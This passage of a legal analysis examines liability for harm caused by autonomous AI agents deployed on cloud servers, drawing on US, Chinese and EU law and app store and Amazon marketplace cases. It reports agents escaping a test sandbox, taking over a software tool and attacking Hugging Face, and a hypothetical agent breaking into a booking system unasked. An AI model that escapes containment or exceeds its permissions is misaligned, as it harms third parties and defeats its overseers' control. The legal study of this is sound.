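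| *Cox* (copyright) | Intent, shown by encouragement or a service tailored to infringement | Safe even if it knows that some customers infringe | At risk if it advertises an unlawful use |

OpenClaw has many lawful uses, so a cloud company that advertises it as an assistant for email and calendars is not encouraging anyone to break the law. An advertisement promising to get customers into sold-out classes by any available means would be different. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* predicts that *Cox* will matter for generative AI services too, though the decision covers only copyright.

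Secondary liability may be impossible in case B, because the user's request was innocent and the agent isn't a legal person that could commit a wrong. The tour company would then have to show that the cloud provider, the developers or the model provider was itself at fault.

### Negligence and defective software

To win a negligence claim, the tour company would have to show that the harm was foreseeable, although nobody at the cloud company could have predicted this particular break-in. Yao discusses Lior's argument that courts should consider the general type of failure, which is foreseeable even when the individual incident isn't. Yao accepts this as a reason to impose some duty of care but doubts that courts can use it to divide the blame among several companies. Lior's argument would help the tour company most against a model provider that had already published warnings about its model's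 reckless behaviour.

An intruder's crime, as in case A, doesn't automatically excuse the company that made it possible. If gateways are closed to keep intruders out, a provider that left one open can hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen an intruder.

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and one traditional factor is whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its danger. This helps explain Ryan Calo's prediction that courts are unlikely to apply it to AI they regard as socially useful. Calo was describing current law, which a legislature could change. Without strict liability, according to Axios, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its AI, which is harder while the industry is still working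 out what safety practices are reasonable.

Calo's prediction is convincing for a general assistant, since sorting email is far less dangerous than blasting. But product liability could still apply, and many states impose it for manufacturing defects without proof of carelessness. Design-defect claims can be closer to negligence claims, because they often depend on whether there was a reasonable alternative design. In case A, that alternative is the developers' closed gateway.

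United States law is less settled than the new European directive on whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third)* defines products mainly as tangible things but can include others that people distribute and use in similar ways. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, much as the EU's Court of Justice later did with the newspaper's horseradish remedy. But the Ninth Circuit also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. An agent that deletes files is closer to the software example than to the book. An identical image distributed to thousands of customers also looks more like a product than a managed agent does.

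### When the only loss is money

Even a clearly careless company may owe the tour company nothing, because most American courts don't let people recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability claims. This restriction, called the economic loss rule, keeps one accident from producing an unlimited number of claims.

California's Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas leak from an underground storage facility near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover these losses in negligence because the leak had not injured anyone in the businesses or damaged their property. California makes an exception when the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant in particular. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the court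 allowed a restaurant to sue a contractor whose slow renovation of its premises had kept customers away. The tour company has no comparable connection to the cloud provider.

The tour company's best reply is that the agent damaged its property, the database, and that this damage caused the lost bookings. Courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. In a California insurance case, *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), an appeals court held that a business that lost its database in a computer crash had suffered no "direct physical loss", because the hardware was unharmed. A defendant would cite the case, although a ruling on the wording of an insurance policy doesn't settle a negligence claim.

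The same rule would apply to the consumer in case A, and their contract with the provider makes it harder to avoid. When a customer's loss comes from a badly performed contract, courts usually limit the customer to claims under that contract. They may allow a negligence claim if the provider also damaged the customer's property, so the disagreement over data matters here too.

### Promises about security

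A provider that advertises a secure image may also break consumer protection law if the gateway is open. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, brought a similar case against the hardware maker ASUS in 2016. ASUS had sold home routers that let customers reach their stored files over the internet, and had advertised this feature as secure. The FTC alleged that the default settings gave anyone on the internet access to the files, and that hackers had reached more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS agreed to run a security programme with independent audits for 20 years.

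The ASUS case closely resembles case A, including the default settings that beginners never changed. But it ended in a settlement, which isn't a precedent, and individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute. State consumer laws let them sue, but the remedies vary. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, customers can recover money they paid to the company but not damages, so the consumer in case A would get back at most the 120 they paid for the server.

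Marketing can also create a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. A state could try the same argument against a cloud company that kept promoting an image it knew was exposing thousands of servers. The state would have to prove that the company actually knew, and it would mainly be seeking a repair, not compensation for the consumer.

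### A break-in that nobody intended

If a person had broken into the booking system, the tour company would have a strong claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act lets a victim sue if losses reach $5,000 within a year, including revenue lost while a system is down, so the company would avoid the argument about purely financial losses. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that the law would be clear for a human intruder, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent.

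The Act is difficult to apply here because its main offences require intent. They apply to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly send it something in order to damage it. One provision covers accidental damage, but only if the access was intentional. The user in case B intended to visit the booking page, which was open to everyone, and knew nothing about the break-in. Someone in Bird's position would be at more risk, as under Chinese criminal law.

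Suing the companies under the Act would be even harder because it bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. The tour company therefore couldn't use it to argue that OpenClaw should have asked for approval or that the provider assembled its image carelessly.

California's computer crime statute also covers people who "knowingly and without permission" cause somebody else's computer to be accessed. This wording suits cases involving agents because the defendant doesn't have to have typed the commands. The claimant must still prove knowledge. A court could ask whether the defendant knew about the particular break-in or only that its agents tended to break into computers, and the lawsuits against OpenAI may produce an answer.

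### AB 316 and proposed laws

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

AB 316 therefore doesn't make anyone liable. In case B, it would stop the user from answering a claim with "the agent did it", but the tour company would still have to show that the user was careless or knew what was happening. Yao also notes that the law settles little about liability between users and developers.

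It's also debatable which cloud companies the law covers. A company that rents out a bare server hasn't developed, modified or used an AI, but a provider that builds an image and selects its model, tools and permissions has arguably modified one. Baidu would easily fit the law's description if it offered DuClaw in California, because it runs the finished agent.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would go much further. Their AI LEAD Act, which has not passed, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises. A deployer could take on a developer's liability by substantially changing the system or deliberately misusing it. A cloud provider that opened a gateway the developers had left closed might have made such a change. The bill would also restrict contract terms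 that waive people's rights, which could matter in case A.

Other measures give victims less:

- **SB 53 (California).** Developers of the most powerful models must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties, but victims can't sue under it. The law does not cover a company merely because it rents out servers.
- **The RAISE Act (New York).** The governor signed this similar law for large developers in December 2025.
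- **The Take It Down Act (federal).** It requires certain platforms to remove sexual images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid report. It shows that Congress can impose a notice duty despite Section 230, but it has nothing to do with break-ins.
- **Child safety bills (federal).** Axios reports that a Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care over features that keep minors engaged, while the version that the House passed leaves this out.

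President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome. An order can't repeal a state statute, so AB 316 stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and another by the research group METR.

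Bot Mutiny summarises the alleged events. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could attack computers, and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing so. The agents were supposed to have no internet access apart from an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. By 26 May they had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet, and on 26 June they took control of the tool. OpenAI shut down the compromised copy on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They used leaked Hugging Face credentials and a malicious dataset, and went from running code on one part of the system to controlling several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours.

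The nonprofit LASST argues that OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute, and cites AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". But AB 316 doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can point out that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face, and LASST can reply that OpenAI restarted the tests after the agents had escaped once. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes this alleged earlier knowledge as central to the complaint.

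LASST was not the victim of the attack, so it has to show its own injury. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages, so even a complete victory wouldn't decide how much a company in the tour company's position should receive. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but according to LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, it was taking no action.

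The state of California filed a broader case on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its safeguards. It wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

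The nuisance claim requires the state to show that OpenAI endangered the public, not that it knew about a particular break-in. This may be why the complaint describes so many other targets, including a software repository and foreign government databases. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

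Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed a third case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other incidents, such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. Florida had already asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October made many of the same accusations that states had recently settled with Meta.

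No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for the attack on Hugging Face. A ruling against it would be less useful against a cloud provider than it might seem, because OpenAI controlled nearly everything:

| | OpenAI in the Hugging Face attack | Cloud provider with an OpenClaw image |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained it and removed safeguards for the test | May preselect another company's model |
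| Task | Told the agents to carry out cyberattack tests | Leaves the task to the user |
| Environment | Built and ran the sandbox | Configured the server at the start; the user can change it |
| Earlier warnings | Had allegedly seen the agents escape | Usually none about a particular customer's agent |
| AB 316 | Developed and used the AI | Arguably modified it |

The comparison is closer for a provider that runs a managed agent on its own model, as Volcano Engine can with ArkClaw and Doubao, though the customer still sets the task. A ruling that general knowledge of an agent's dangerous tendencies is enough would worry these companies most, because many of them have published warnings about those tendencies.

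### The test cases under United States law

If California law applies to case A, the consumer could recover very little, even if the provider was careless and neither Section 230 nor the intruder's crime protects it from liability. If the provider uses terms like AWS's, the contract limits its liability to the 120 the consumer has paid, and the economic loss rule may block a separate negligence claim.

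The consumer has two ways around this. They could persuade the court that deleted photographs are damaged property, though the provider would argue that its contractual cap covers negligence as well. They could also try to prove gross negligence, since California courts generally don't let a company waive liability for it in advance. A provider that kept publishing the same image after receiving reports of intruders would have serious difficulty defending against that claim, while one engineer's unnoticed mistake would probably count as ordinary negligence.

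If both arguments succeeded and the court put 20% of the blame on the consumer for having no backup, the provider would owe 6,400. The intruder's share of the blame would not by itself reduce this further in California, where each wrongdoer is generally liable for the victim's whole financial loss. If the arguments failed, the consumer would recover 120 at most. A German court applying the new product liability rules could award the full 8,000 regardless of the contract's terms.

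In case B the tour company would probably bear most or all of the 100,000. It can't show that the user intended the break-in or was careless. The cloud provider configured the server properly and helped nobody commit a wrong. The developers could answer a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim with the statute's exclusion for negligent design, and a negligence claim with the economic loss rule.

The model provider is the most promising defendant. In California it couldn't argue in its defense that the agent acted autonomously, and its published warnings might show that it knew the model took reckless steps. The tour company would still need an expert to show that reasonable training or monitoring would have prevented the break-in. It would also have to persuade a judge to treat the corrupted database as damaged property.

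Complaining to the cloud provider would also help less than it would in China or the EU. An American provider has no general duty to act on a notice, and under *Taamneh* its inaction would rarely amount to aiding the attack. The tour company would do better to ask a court to make the provider identify its customer. The company could then tell the customer what the agent was doing. If the customer let it continue, that could establish the knowledge or intent that the claim had lacked.

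## What app stores and online marketplaces show

Long before cloud providers offered AI agents, Apple and Amazon were in court over apps and goods that they distributed but other people made. Judges had to decide whether such a company was more like a landlord, who usually isn't responsible for what a tenant sells, or a shopkeeper, who is often responsible for what the shop sells. Their answers varied between countries, and even between American states, but they looked at many of the same facts.

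### Pirated books in Apple's Chinese store

In 2010 the Encyclopedia of China Publishing House found unauthorised copies of its encyclopedia on sale in Apple's App Store. It sued Apple, and in 2012 a Beijing court awarded it 520,000 yuan. According to The Next Web's *Chinese encyclopedia wins $86,000 in lawsuit against Apple over App Store piracy* (2012), the court held Apple responsible because it had approved the app and taken a share of the revenue. China IP News' *Apple Appeals Verdict of Copyright Payment* (2013) reports that Apple appealed, arguing that it only provided technology and did not operate iTunes.

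The same court ruled against Apple again on 27 December 2012, in cases brought by eight authors and the digital publisher Chinese All. Apple argued that it was a hardware business, that a Luxembourg company, iTunes S.A.R.L., ran the store, and that the store had removed the pirated apps after receiving a valid notice. *Copyright Dispute Between Apple and Chinese Authors* (Wu, 2013) explains why these defences failed. The court treated Apple as the real operator because developers signed their agreements with Apple Inc. and its name appeared on customers' invoices. Apple also selected which apps to distribute and earned money directly from paid downloads. The court held that a company in this position had to take more care, and ordered Apple to pay 1.03 million yuan of the 13.78 million claimed.

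Chinese courts have repeatedly ruled against Apple in copyright cases. In April 2013, a court awarded about $118,000 to the novelist Mai Jia and two other writers, according to AppleInsider's *Chinese court fines Apple $118K over e-book copyright violations*. Ye, in *Apple to pay US$1.9 million to online Chinese publisher for copyright infringement*, reports that in 2021 a court in Tianjin ordered Apple to pay 12 million yuan to a subsidiary of Chinese All (COL Digital Publishing Group) because Apple had not done enough to check several apps that contained popular novels.

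China's Supreme People's Court issued rules for disputes over infringing uploads in December 2012. Stanford CIS's *WILMAP*, a guide to internet liability laws, explains that a platform has no general duty to monitor uploads but must take more care if it profits directly from infringing material. Ordinary advertising and service fees do not count as direct profit.

This distinction would help a cloud company that rents out a bare server, because the rent is an ordinary service fee. A commission on a third party's image looks much more like Apple's share of a book sale. The provider's own image is harder to classify, because customers pay only the usual rent and get OpenClaw free, but the provider publishes the image to attract paying customers.

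Chinese courts have also required more checking of popular items. In a case about pirated books on Baidu's document-sharing site, a Beijing court accepted that Baidu couldn't check every upload. But Baidu counted views and downloads, so the court thought it should investigate a work once the count passed a certain level. The higher court agreed in 2014, though neither court specified the level. Cloud companies have similar counts, so they could reasonably test an image that 10,000 customers have started more thoroughly than one that only three have started. Tencent could do the same with the most downloaded skills on SkillHub.

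### China's rules for app distribution

The Cyberspace Administration of China's revised rules on mobile apps took effect on 1 August 2022, according to Rajah & Tann's *China Publishes Revised Provisions on the Administration of Information Services*. Linklaters' *China’s new rules regulating mobile apps took effect on 1 August 2022* explains that they cover app stores, mini-program platforms and browser plug-in platforms. A platform must verify who supplies each app, review new apps and updates before listing them, and stop distributing those that break the rules.

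Rules written for mobile apps probably don't cover a catalogue of server images. A skill store is a closer fit, because a skill adds functions to a program much as a browser plug-in does. If regulators applied the rules to SkillHub, Tencent would have to review the skills it copied from ClawHub. The rules would not give the victim of a malicious skill a separate right to compensation.

Identifying the supplier also mattered in the WeChat case, in which the courts found Tencent not liable for pirated psychology tutorials. The Hangzhou Internet Court said that Tencent should verify mini-program developers' real names and publish them so that copyright owners could sue the right person. According to Wang (2022), in *Application of the "Notice and Takedown Rule" to New Types of Network*, the appeal court cleared Tencent for different reasons. It did not regard mini-programs as mere network access,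 and it said a valid notice could require Tencent to do something short of deleting a whole program.

China's consumer protection law goes further for online marketplaces. If the marketplace can't give a consumer the seller's real name, address and working contact details, the consumer can claim compensation from the marketplace itself. Someone who bought a faulty OpenClaw image for private use from a seller that then disappeared could try to claim compensation from a Chinese cloud marketplace under this rule. The rule wouldn't help the tour company, because it bought nothing on the marketplace.

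### The fake wallet

Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao downloaded Toast Plus, an app that posed as a cryptocurrency wallet, from Apple's American store. They said it stole about $5,000 from Diep and $500,000 from Nagao (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230 Ruling*). They sued Apple for distributing the app while describing its store as safe and trustworthy.

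On 27 March 2024, the Ninth Circuit rejected five of the claims under Section 230, according to Communications Litigation Today's *9th Circuit Panel Remands ‘Toast Plus’ Consumer Protection Claims vs. Apple* (2024). But it let Diep and Nagao rewrite three consumer protection claims. The court reasoned in *Diep v. Apple* (2024) that these claims concerned Apple's own statements about the store and its review process, not its decision to authorise the app. Apple's terms didn't help it because a company "cannot disclaim liability for its own false, misleading, or fraudulent statements", as Courthouse News quotes the court.

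*Diep* is an unpublished decision, so it doesn't bind other judges, but it is a useful guide to a dispute over a third party's cloud image. A marketplace that merely listed a malicious image would have a fairly good Section 230 defence in the western states. The defence would be much weaker if the marketplace had promised that its staff checked every image for security and they hadn't.

The provider in case A is in a worse position than Apple was, because it opened the gateway itself, whereas Apple failed to notice that a stranger had written Toast Plus to steal money.

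### Casino chips and commissions

Social casino apps let people bet virtual chips on simulated slot machines. Players who run out can buy more through the app store's payment system, and the store keeps a commission. Since 2020, people who lost money this way have been suing Apple, Google and Meta, arguing that the games are illegal gambling.

The trial court's order in *In re Google Play Store* separates the claims that the platforms promoted the games, that they processed payments for chips, and that they helped developers get players to spend more. In 2022 Judge Edward Davila held that Section 230 blocked the claims about promotion and helping developers but not those about payments. He wrote that the payment claims were "grounded in the platforms’ own bad acts", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Punts On Online Gamblers' Suits Against Tech Platforms*. The Ninth Circuit dismissed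 the first appeals without deciding whether he was right.

In September 2025, Davila again refused to apply Section 230 to the payments. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reports that the players still lost most of their claims because he found that most states' laws on recovering gambling losses didn't apply to the technology companies. He also authorised another appeal, which was still before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026.

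Apple (2026) argues in that appeal that Section 230 also covers payment processing. The companies say they could avoid liability only by monitoring every app whose payments they handle. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation supporting the players, responds by citing what American lawyers call the moderator's dilemma. Congress worried that if removing some bad posts made a website responsible for everything on it, the website would either police every post or stop moderating. EPIC says Section 230 should block claims that force that choice on a company, and that a claim over taking payments for illegal gambling doesn't force it.

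In August the Ninth Circuit held that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a Section 230 loss in a case about social media design, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) reports. That decision shouldn't by itself end the casino appeal, because Davila specifically authorised it.

If his reasoning is upheld, a cloud marketplace that charges customers for a third party's image may be unable to use Section 230 as a defense against claims about the sale. But a claimant who gets past Section 230 still needs a law that makes the marketplace liable, as the casino players' other losses in court show.

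EPIC's argument applies well to case A. A cloud provider can check the gateway in its own image without inspecting anything its customers upload, so holding the provider responsible doesn't create the moderator's dilemma.

### Age checks

Legislatures can also tell a distributor exactly what to check. In March 2025, Utah passed the first American law on age checks in app stores, and Texas and Louisiana soon followed. Under these laws, the store must establish each user's age and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Utah's law, as passed, also lets families sue the store over violations.

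A federal judge blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, just before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech. He compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door and get parental consent before selling a child a book. Texas appealed. The ruling didn't block other states' laws.

A law requiring cloud companies to ship OpenClaw with its gateway closed would be easier to defend. It would set a safety standard for software without stopping anyone from reading or downloading anything. It would also be cheaper to comply with, since the company would check each image rather than each customer.

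### When Amazon counts as the seller

Amazon lets other businesses sell through its website. Some post the goods themselves, while others use Fulfilled by Amazon, under which Amazon stores the goods in its warehouses and delivers them. American courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is liable under state product liability law when these goods hurt someone:

| Case | What happened | Who stored and sent the product | Result for Amazon |
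|---|---|---|---|
| *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019, Maryland law) | A headlamp set fire to a house | Amazon | Not liable |
| *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019, Pennsylvania law) | A dog collar broke, and the leash sprang back and blinded the owner in one eye | The seller | Could be liable, but the full court later set the decision aside |
| *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020, California) | A replacement laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer | Amazon | Could be liable |
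| *Stiner v. Amazon* (2020, Ohio) | A teenager died after taking caffeine powder | The seller | Not liable |
| *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021, California) | A hoverboard caught fire and burned the buyer | The seller | Could be liable |
| *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021, Texas) | A small child swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | Not liable |

Heather Oberdorf bought the collar from a seller called The Furry Gang, which neither she nor Amazon could find after the accident. Applying Pennsylvania law, the appeals court considered whether Amazon was the only company she could realistically sue, whether liability would encourage it to improve safety, whether it could keep dangerous goods out of circulation better than she could, and whether it could spread the cost of compensation. Two of the three judges answered yes to all four questions. They pointed out that Amazon could remove a seller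 from its website at any time, and that sellers could communicate with customers only through Amazon, which made it easier for sellers to disappear.

The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the decision. The court asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court for guidance, but Oberdorf and Amazon settled in 2020 before it answered. *Oberdorf* is therefore useful for its reasoning but isn't a precedent.

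*Bolger* is still good law in California. Amazon stored the battery, took Angela Bolger's money, and shipped it to her in an Amazon box. It also set the terms on which the seller could offer goods and restricted the seller's contact with her. The court didn't think it mattered whether anyone called Amazon a retailer, a distributor or a "facilitator", because Amazon had put itself between the seller and the buyer. A year later, *Loomis* extended this reasoning to goods that never passed through Amazon's warehouses.

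The courts that ruled for Amazon gave more weight to ownership. In *Erie* and *McMillan*, Amazon stored the goods in its warehouses but never owned them, and the judges considered a seller to be someone who transfers ownership. The facts in *McMillan* were otherwise very close to those in *Bolger*, and in both cases the seller did not answer the lawsuit. In *Stiner*, Ohio's Supreme Court found that Amazon had too little control over a powder that its seller had packed and shipped.

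The ownership test would favour cloud companies, because distributing OpenClaw doesn't transfer ownership of the code. The MIT licence only lets people use and copy it. In Texas, a marketplace offering somebody else's image could argue that it sold nothing. The argument is weaker for an image the provider built, because the provider in case A created the fault, whereas Amazon delivered the headlamp as it received it.

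In 2021 Amazon began paying many claims of less than $1,000 itself when a third-party seller's defective product caused injury or damage. A cloud marketplace could do the same for faulty images. This would spare customers from pursuing a seller over a small loss, but it would fall far short of the 8,000 in case A.

### Amazon and the safety regulator

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees consumer product recalls, decided unanimously in July 2024 that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods sold through its Fulfilled by Amazon programme. The case involved more than 400,000 items, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that failed flammability standards.

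Amazon said it was only an intermediary and logistics provider, much like a delivery service, according to Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety*. The CPSC replied that Amazon was also involved in pricing, payment, customer service, refunds and recalls. An administrative judge had already reached the same conclusion about Amazon's role, as Arnold & Porter's *Amazon Is a CPSA Distributor of Products* (2024) explains.

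The CPSC's final order, issued in January 2025, required Amazon to refund anyone who proved they had destroyed or thrown away an affected product, and to send the agency monthly progress reports for five years (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). Amazon sued in Maryland two months later, challenging the agency's constitutional position and the scope of its order, according to Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon*. The two sides then began settlement talks, and in February 2026 the judge gave them more time, postponing further filings until at least April (Product Safety Letter, *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April*, 2026).

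The order concerns recalls, so it doesn't decide who compensates an injured person. But it is a good model for what a cloud provider should do when it finds an open gateway in an image that customers are already using. Recalling software would be much easier than finding and replacing hairdryers, because customers wouldn't have to return anything.

### The facts that decided these cases

Six facts come up repeatedly:

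- **Selection.** Apple approved each app before selling it, and Amazon could remove a seller.
- **Payment.** Apple's share of book sales counted against it in Beijing, and its casino commissions may take it outside Section 230. Payment alone didn't make Amazon liable in Texas.
- **Handling.** Amazon stored and delivered Bolger's battery. Handling mattered less in *Loomis*, and in Texas it wasn't enough.
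- **Promotion.** Apple's description of its store as safe kept part of *Diep* alive. Promoting somebody else's casino game did not get past Section 230.
- **Knowledge.** Baidu could see from its download counts which documents deserved a check. Chinese courts treat such information as a reason to investigate.
- **A missing maker.** Oberdorf couldn't find the seller of the collar. American courts disagree about whether that is a reason to make the marketplace pay.

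The four kinds of cloud offer differ considerably on these facts. The scores below show how strongly each fact supports holding the cloud provider responsible for a fault in the software:

| Fact | Bare server | Provider's own image | Third party's image in its marketplace | Managed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Weak: the user chooses OpenClaw | Strong: the provider chooses the software and version | Medium: the provider decides which sellers to admit | Strong: the provider chooses and replaces versions |
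| Payment | Weak: ordinary rent | Medium: rent that the image helps to attract | Medium, or strong if the provider takes a commission | Strong: customers pay for the agent itself |
| Handling | Weak: the user installs it | Strong: the provider builds and configures it | Medium: the provider stores and starts a copy | Strong: the provider runs it |
| Promotion | Weak, unless the provider recommends OpenClaw | Strong: the provider advertises it by name | Medium: a listing, or strong if the provider vouches for its safety | Strong: the provider may sell it under its own brand |
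| Knowledge | Weak until someone complains | Strong for the original settings | Medium: the provider could test the image, and sees how many people start it | Strong for the settings and version |
| Missing maker | Weak: the foundation is easy to identify | Strong: the provider is itself the maker of the image | Strong if the seller has disappeared | Strong: the provider supplies the finished agent |

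Courts give the facts different weights, so counting the entries can't predict who would win. A Texas judge might treat ownership as decisive, while a California judge would look at the provider's whole role in the transaction. The scores for the provider's own image are the most useful, because several courts would probably hold a company responsible for a fault it introduced, whatever their view of Amazon's liability.

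A third party's image, such as NetBridgeData's with its open port and guessable token, is the closest match to an Amazon listing, and liability for it is the hardest to predict. In California, a buyer could use *Bolger* to argue that the marketplace had placed itself between buyer and seller. The marketplace would answer that *Bolger* concerned a battery, and that deleted files are not an injury and may not count as property damage.

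### Phones, parcels and rented servers

An app store usually has more power over an app than a cloud provider has over software on a rented server. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Apple reviews apps before publishing them and requires apps with user posts to filter content and let users report abuse and block people. Apple removed the social network Tumblr from its store in 2018 for failing to filter child abuse material properly. Removal stops new downloads, and the companies behind phone operating systems can sometimes delete installed copies too. In March 2011, Google remotely deleted a group of malicious apps from people's Android phones.

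On a rented server, the customer can replace any file, including the ones that came with the image. A provider that wants to stop one dangerous program may have to stop the entire server, as in the Locojoy case. With a managed agent like DuClaw, Baidu has nearly the same control as an app store, because it can update or withdraw the agent for everyone at once.

Agents also change after delivery. A dog collar with a weak ring is as weak in the warehouse as in the customer's home, so Amazon could in theory have tested it. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its memory, the skills it has installed and the text it reads. Two customers who start identical images on Monday may have agents that act very differently by Friday. Apps can also change after Apple approves them, when a developer loads new content from its own server, but the developer makes that change deliberately. In case B,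 nobody decided that the agent should break into a booking system.

The marketplace cases are therefore a much better guide to case A than to case B. An open gateway resembles the weak ring because both defects were there from the start and an inspection would have found them. In case B, an inspector could have tested the image for weeks without seeing the agent do anything wrong.

In the Chinese book cases, the authors won even though they had no contract with Apple. But they had copyright, which gives an author a claim against anyone who copies or distributes the work without permission, and the developer of an app containing a pirated novel has obviously done wrong. The tour company has no comparable right to its lost bookings, so it would first have to show that somebody connected with the agent had done something wrong.
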